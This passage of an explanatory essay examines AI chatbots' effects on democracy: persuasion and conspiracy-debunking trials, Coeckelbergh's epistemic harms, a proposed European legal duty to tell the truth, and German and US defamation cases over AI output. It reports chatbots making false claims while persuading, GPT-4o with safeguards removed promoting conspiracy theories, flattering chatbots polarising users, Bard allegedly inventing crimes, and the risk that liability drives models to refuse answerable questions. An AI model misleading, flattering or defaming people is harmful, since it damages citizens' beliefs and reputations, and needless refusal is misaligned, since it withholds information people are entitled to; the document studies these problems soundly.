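Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though they had been told to be factual. Lin and colleagues used an AI model to rate the claims. That model might have been politically biased, but politically balanced groups of ordinary people found the same difference. Gordon Pennycook, another senior researcher on the study, points out that right-leaning social media users also share more inaccurate information than left-leaning ones. The models may have learned from such posts, though the experiment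 can't establish that.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A persuasive chatbot can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later.

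In this trial the model persuaded people without losing accuracy. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. This fits Rand's explanation, because a model arguing against a well-known conspiracy theory can use plenty of true evidence.

In *Editorial Expression of Concern*, Phelan reports that the study's researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The reduction is still about 20%.

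Follow-up studies have mostly tested why chatbot persuasion works and where else it might work. *Just the Facts*, which found a similar fall in belief, varied the AI's instructions. The only change that greatly weakened the effect was telling the AI to persuade without facts and arguments. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Talking to an AI made them less confident in those claims, and arguments tailored to their values worked no better than plain information.

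Chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even before fact-checkers have gathered much evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments run soon after the attempts to assassinate Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in the new theories about each event.

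### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot is better at persuading people of the truth than of falsehoods. Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for or against it.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
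|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the chatbot was free to lie, it promoted the theories about as well as it debunked them, and people found it more informative when it promoted them. Debunking did have some advantages. When the chatbot argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

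Telling the model to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead people by nearly two-thirds, but reduced its ability to correct them only a little. This seems at odds with the finding that made-up information added nothing to persuasion on political issues, but most policy debates have true facts on both sides, whereas about nine in ten of these theories were false. A model that sticks to the truth has little to say for a false theory. It can still mislead by choosing facts selectively, which may be why belief rose by 4.6 points even under the accuracy instruction.

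The damage was reversible. After the model with no safeguards had promoted a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief ended up 5.8 points lower than at the start. But everyone in the experiment got this correction straight away, and a real propagandist wouldn't offer one. Safeguards may help more, since GPT-5.2, a newer model, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory, but a propagandist could choose another model.

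### From a paid conversation to an election

A campaign can't pay every voter to talk to its chatbot. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, and most stayed longer, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting. But they had already agreed to take a survey, whereas many voters would delete a political message unread.

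In Chen and colleagues' study, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns. A campaign can also show a video to people who would never choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot.

Suppose a campaign gets 2% of an electorate of one million to talk to its chatbot. Half of those 20,000 people support the other candidate, and one in 20 of that half switches sides. Those 500 switches change the margin by 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the electorate, which could decide only a very close race.

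Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the 2026 study five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore do best to use a chatbot in the last few weeks, when its rivals are also busiest.

Participants heard a chatbot argue one side, with no reply from the other. If both campaigns had equally good chatbots, the chatbots' effects would partly cancel out, though voters would hear more false claims from each. Labelling messages as AI-written probably wouldn't protect people much, since Lin and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to AI and changed their minds anyway.

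Companies that make popular chatbots are the least limited by reach. Many people already ask these systems about politics, so a developer that made its chatbot favour one party wouldn't need to attract an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power even if every campaign had equal access to it.

### Whether the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argue that people worry too much about generative AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises some of their reasons. More polished misinformation may look less authentic, and AI does little to improve the systems that deliver targeted messages. Most people don't pay attention to personalised messages, so these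 have little effect on them. Similarly, publishing more false articles does little harm if nobody reads them.

Trials since then support them on personalisation, which added less than half a point. Their view of persuasion has held up less well. In 2023 they could fairly call it unproven that AI content would be more persuasive, but chatbots have since outperformed campaign videos and expert debaters. Their argument about attention still stands, because every large effect was measured in people who had agreed to take part in a study.

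Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, found that the large effects many people had predicted for the 2024 elections didn't happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026. The Canadian and Polish experiments took place just before real votes, but they measured how a chatbot could affect volunteers rather than how campaigns affected the electorate. ISD's audit of June 2026 supports the sceptics, since ordinary chatbots refuted most of the false claims about elections.

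Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. This makes the trials more relevant than they would have been in 2023, but the reports don't show that any votes changed. A campaign could test this by using a chatbot only in randomly chosen districts and comparing their election results with those of the other districts.

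## The harm to democracy and a proposed legal duty to tell the truth

Democracies have always held elections with many badly informed voters, so whether chatbots' errors harm democracy depends on both how much citizens need to know and how often the errors mislead them. Coeckelbergh argues that language models endanger the knowledge that democracy needs. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a European law that would require developers to reduce the harm.

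### Coeckelbergh's five problems

Coeckelbergh distinguishes five problems and argues that each could damage democracy:

1. People believe falsehoods, whether a model made them up by accident or a campaign used it to spread them. They then vote and argue on a false basis.
2. People can no longer tell what is true, so they stop trusting anything they hear.
3. People hear only their own side, and some conclude that every group has its own truth. Debate then changes nobody's mind.
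4. People stop caring about truth, perhaps partly because their machines don't seem to care either. Power goes to whoever has the best rhetoric.
5. Models keep repeating what was true in the past, a loop he calls epistemic incest. Public debate then misses what citizens think and feel now.

He connects these problems to democracy through epistemic agency, the control people have over their own beliefs. Someone who accepts a chatbot's claim without checking it, or who never hears an objection, has less of this control. In his view they also have less political control, because voting and debating depend on making up one's own mind.

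For the second problem, Coeckelbergh turns to the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she wrote that the ideal subject of totalitarian rule is someone who no longer distinguishes fact from fiction, rather than a convinced Nazi or Communist. Evidence is no use to such a person, though it might still persuade someone who believes one false story. Arendt was describing regimes that created this confusion deliberately. Coeckelbergh thinks widespread use of language models could also produce it by accident. Arendt's work is a good reason to fear such confusion, but it can't show that chatbots cause it.

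The fifth problem can arise even if every answer is true. Coeckelbergh borrows the philosopher Daniel Innerarity's point that democracies always decide with incomplete knowledge, while AI can create the impression that everything is already known. A council that gets an answer from a chatbot that seems complete may see no need to ask its residents.

### How much citizens need to know

How serious these problems are depends on what democracy is for. The last column of the table shows which are most worrying under each theory of democracy.

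| Theory of democracy | What it asks of citizens | Most relevant harm |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal (Joseph Schumpeter) | Choose between competing elites at elections | Errors that stop people voting or mislead them about who is standing |
| Deliberative (Jürgen Habermas) | Take part in open, rational and informed debate | Bubbles, and indifference to truth |
| Republican (Philip Pettit) | Deliberate about the common good | Loss of a shared understanding of the public interest |
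| Epistemic (Hélène Landemore, David Estlund) | Reach good decisions together | False or outdated beliefs that make decisions worse |

Schumpeter thought it unrealistic to expect citizens to do much more than choose their leaders. On his theory, a voter who has heard only one side can still help to remove a government. A wrong registration deadline would do more damage than one-sided information, because it could stop her from voting.

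Coeckelbergh claims that democracy doesn't work without epistemic agency, even if democracy means only voting. That goes too far, since the minimal theory requires voters to know almost nothing. His better argument is that people who share no facts may start to threaten or attack their opponents, and even a minimal democracy needs candidates and voters to be safe. But most of his case depends on accepting a more demanding theory of democracy.

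That choice concerns how democracy ought to work, so no experiment could settle it. Other steps in the argument are empirical. Audits of voting information found that models do produce falsehoods, but the argument also requires that people believe the falsehoods and end up worse informed than they would otherwise have been. In the British trial of political knowledge, people learned about as much from chatbots as from search engines. The evidence on bubbles is mixed. Chatbots instructed to flatter made political views more extreme, while a standard chatbot brought people's decisions closer together.

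There is much less evidence that chatbots make people give up on telling true from false, or stop caring about the difference. The persuasion trials measured only what people believed. Coeckelbergh presents his paper as an overview of risks and accepts that democracies had trouble with truth long before language models. A fair test would therefore compare chatbots with the newspapers, search engines and social media that people would use instead.

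### Models as advisers

Models might also improve what citizens and their representatives know. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) considers whether models could replace the human experts who advise mid-sized democratic assemblies. Experts are scarce in most of the world and often struggle to explain their work to lay people. They may also face pressure from interest groups or colleagues. A model is available at any hour, can rephrase an answer in simpler words, and can draw on law, economics and computer science at once. It has no career to protect, although the company that trained it has its own interests.

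Špecián expects invented facts to be a smaller problem than a mismatch of values. A model that advises an assembly has to select what to emphasise and how to frame it, so even a perfectly accurate one could steer members towards goals they don't share. He relies on deliberation and majority voting to limit the damage from bad advice, and suggests having several models debate one another.

Voting corrects errors well only if the errors are fairly independent. Suppose 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if the voters judge independently, but only 60% of the time if they all follow one model that is right 60% of the time. Debate between models would help only if they didn't make the same mistakes.

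Chatbots may also bring more people into public debate, for example by helping people with language impairments write to public authorities. Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Language models, truthfulness and the social nature of knowledge*, a talk from October 2023, makes this point but also warns that when people can't tell who wrote what, they may distrust public communication and withdraw from it. A country could therefore have more people writing even as trust in what they write falls.

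### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues worry less about blatant inventions than about subtle errors that only an expert would notice. They are concerned with "careless speech", which they define as text that a model generates in response to a factual question and presents as authoritative or correct. The text must also have at least one of seven faults: false or invented facts, sources from a single viewpoint, missing context, no sign of uncertainty, no references, references unrelated to the text, or inaccurate summaries of the sources.

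This definition is very broad. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia but gives no reference. It works better as a list of things for developers to improve than as a test of whether someone has broken the law.

Wachter and colleagues distinguish careless speech from bullshit. They think Frankfurt's term would suit a model with no further training or safeguards, but developers add constraints, and some of these aim at truth. They also distinguish their idea from that of the political theorist Hyvönen, who had earlier used "careless speech" to mean political noise intended to stop debate. AI companies presumably don't intend this.

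The immediate harm is that someone forms a false belief, but the harm also accumulates over time. The clearest example began without AI. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote most of the Scots-language Wikipedia by looking up individual words in a dictionary and keeping the English sentence structure. The pages had few readers, so hardly anyone checked them. Developers often train models on Wikipedia, and in January 2024 ChatGPT answered a request for Scots as though it were English with an accent. Those pages may not have caused that answer, but the example illustrates how an error could pass from a trusted source into a model and then to its users.

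Such harm is hard to sue over. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong date and a million readers each lose a minute because of it. Together they lose nearly 17,000 hours, but no one loses enough to go to court, and most will never learn that the date was wrong. Wachter and colleagues compare this with environmental damage, which may also be serious in total without being obvious to any one person.

The cumulative harm is less certain than the individual errors. Wachter and colleagues rely partly on early experiments in recursive training, and later experiments found much less damage when developers kept the original human data. Their concern that models favour majority accounts of history has better support, because models' answers contain a narrower range of claims than web search results do.

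### What European law already requires

Wachter and colleagues looked for existing duties to tell the truth that might extend to AI companies. They found several, but none that fits.

| Area of European law | Relevant duty | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | Journalists should publish reliable information | It also protects incorrect statements, and AI companies may not count as journalists |
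| Advertising | Advertisers must not mislead consumers | A general-purpose chatbot isn't an advertisement |
| Archives and libraries | National laws require accurate records | These laws don't cover AI companies |
| Research | Researchers should seek and report knowledge honestly | The main European charter isn't enforceable and might cover only a company's researchers |
| AI Act | Developers must document models and manage serious risks | It contains no general duty to produce true output |
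| Product liability | Companies pay for injury, property damage or lost data | A false belief is none of these |
| Digital Services Act | Large platforms must limit disinformation | It applies to services that host content, while a model creates it |

Human rights law is a weak basis for a legal duty to tell the truth because it mainly binds public bodies. Wachter and colleagues find the rules for archives and libraries more promising, because people use chatbots for much the same purpose. But a library usually keeps documents that other people wrote, while a model writes a new answer each time, so rules on accurate record-keeping would need substantial changes.

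They also examined a proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since dropped. It would have been little help, because a claimant would have had to prove that the company was at fault, that the fault caused the output, and that the output caused the damage.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to watermark certain outputs. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that a non-binding code of practice on the transparency of machine-generated content appeared in 2026. Wachter and colleagues welcome the labels but point out that they do not show whether an answer is accurate, since true and false answers carry the same mark. The marks could still help developers keep machine-written text out of training data, as long as they survive copying and editing.

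### From autocomplete to AI summaries

Wachter and colleagues find a German case about Google's autocomplete the most useful precedent. When people typed the name of a businessman who ran a food supplement company, Google used other users' searches to suggest adding "fraud" and "Scientology", although he had no connection with either. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour, because users expect such suggestions to have some connection with the person. But the court required Google to act only once it knew about the problem.

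In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), went further in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. Two related publishing companies complained about the overview that appeared when someone searched for their online shop together with the German word for a scam, which autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes", said the shop was known for dubious business practices, listed its supposed tricks and advised readers what to do. It had confused the publishers with other companies, and the first source it cited didn't mention the publishers.

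The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, and a similar overview was still appearing eight days later. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it had to act only on obvious violations, and that users could check the links. LG München I rejected these arguments and held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it arranged the material in its own way and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The publishers probably could not have sued those websites over claims the sites had never published.

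The court also explained why search engines' usual protection didn't apply. People can manage without AI summaries, but they couldn't find their way around the internet without search results. Google can also compare a summary with the pages behind it without contacting their owners. The possibility that readers will check a false statement doesn't normally excuse whoever published it. The court added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

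LG München I banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court didn't decide whether Google must act before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained. Google said it would appeal, according to the magazine Security Management.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their systems generate. He cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. According to Grünecker, it held that users understand the summaries as drawn from other people's websites. The Munich and Berlin rulings concern different kinds of claim, so both could stand, but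 the courts disagree about how ordinary readers understand the summaries.

Data protection law didn't help the publishers, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person could try to use the GDPR's right to erasure. Erasing the claim would be simple if it came from a stored page, but much harder if it came from the model's weights, which contain no separate entry to delete.

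### A test of malice in Delaware

Public figures have a harder time winning defamation cases in America because they have to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This recklessness resembles the indifference of Frankfurt's bullshitter, but a court looks for it in the company, so it need not decide whether a chatbot has a mind.

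The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google, alleging that its Bard chatbot had accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the case continue (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Starbuck claims that Google deliberately biased the model against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls this a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice, because Starbuck says he learned of the bias from the chatbot itself.

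The judge said it was too early to rule out that the tool could understand its own programming. The tool's account of how its makers designed it seems very weak evidence, since a model that invents crimes could also invent that account. The ruling only allows the case to go ahead. Starbuck dropped a similar case against Meta.

The German court applied a different test. An order to stop repeating a false claim requires no proof of fault, so the Munich publishers didn't have to show what anyone at Google knew or intended. But both cases concern false statements about a particular person or company. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's mistake can't sue for defamation, and neither can someone who has read a one-sided history of a war.

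### What the proposed duty would add

The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose doesn't depend on finding such a victim. It would apply to developers of both general-purpose and specialised models, and to commercial products built on them. Companies would have to:

- bring their models' output closer to the facts;
- use diverse and representative sources, instead of favouring whatever the training text repeats most often;
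- report to public institutions and civil society on how they do this;
- involve the public in decisions about training and safeguards, and consult local groups on especially contentious topics.

Despite the paper's title, the duty is to take care, not to be right every time. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies could meet it partly by having models indicate uncertainty, but they leave open how much error the law should tolerate.

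They argue that developers have too little incentive to prioritize truth. This argument is less convincing than it was in 2024, because models have since become much more accurate on tests such as AA-Omniscience without a law requiring it. But those tests don't measure whether an answer leaves out a minority's account of events, so the argument for requiring representative sources is stronger than the argument for requiring accuracy alone.

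### Who decides what is true

Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body, public or private, should decide what is true. Their account of truth is procedural, concerned with how people investigate, justify and challenge claims. This approach works reasonably well for disputed history or policy, where a good answer explains the main positions and the evidence for each.

It works less well when there is a single right answer. Arizona law sets the deadline for correcting a ballot signature, so consulting a wide range of people wouldn't improve the answer. On a question such as whether vaccines cause autism, giving each side equal space would make the answer worse. A workable law would probably have to distinguish questions that an official record or strong evidence can settle from those that call for several views. Somebody would still have to decide which group each question belongs in,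 and many political arguments are about that decision.

A government could also abuse the duty. If companies must report to public institutions on how they align models with the facts, a government hostile to criticism could demand that the models follow its own version of the facts. Wachter and colleagues want public involvement partly to prevent private companies from controlling the truth, but their proposal would need equally strong protection against the state. Independent courts would help, and so would a rule that lets officials examine a company's procedures but not order changes to particular answers.

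A related objection is that such a duty could restrict freedom of expression. European law protects people who say things that are wrong, and the European Court of Human Rights has declined to arbitrate historical truth. One reply is that a chatbot has no opinions to protect. According to Security Management, the Munich court took roughly this view and held that an algorithm's statements lack the protection that a person's have. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects people's freedom to receive information, so a rule that removes answers affects readers even if the chatbot has no rights.

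### The risk of silent models

The duty might also lead companies to limit their models' answers. Suppose a company earns one cent from each answer and has to pay €100 for each false one. Answering is profitable only if the chance of an error is below one in 10,000, so the company would refuse many questions that its model could probably answer correctly. Users might accept a small risk of error, but the company would have to pay for the errors. Grünecker raises a similar concern about the Munich ruling, that treating every generated response as the company's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation.

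A duty concerning procedures would give companies less reason to make their models refuse questions than a payment for each error would. Some reason would remain, because a refusal contains no factual claims and so isn't careless speech. Yet Wachter and colleagues warn that models which refuse to discuss genocide or violence against minorities could help erase those events from history. Blandness is also a danger, because readers can't tell which sentences to check if a model attaches the same warning to all of them.

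Regulators could reduce both risks by requiring companies to report refusals as well as errors, broken down by subject and language. They could then see whether a model had become more accurate about a subject or had just stopped answering questions about it.
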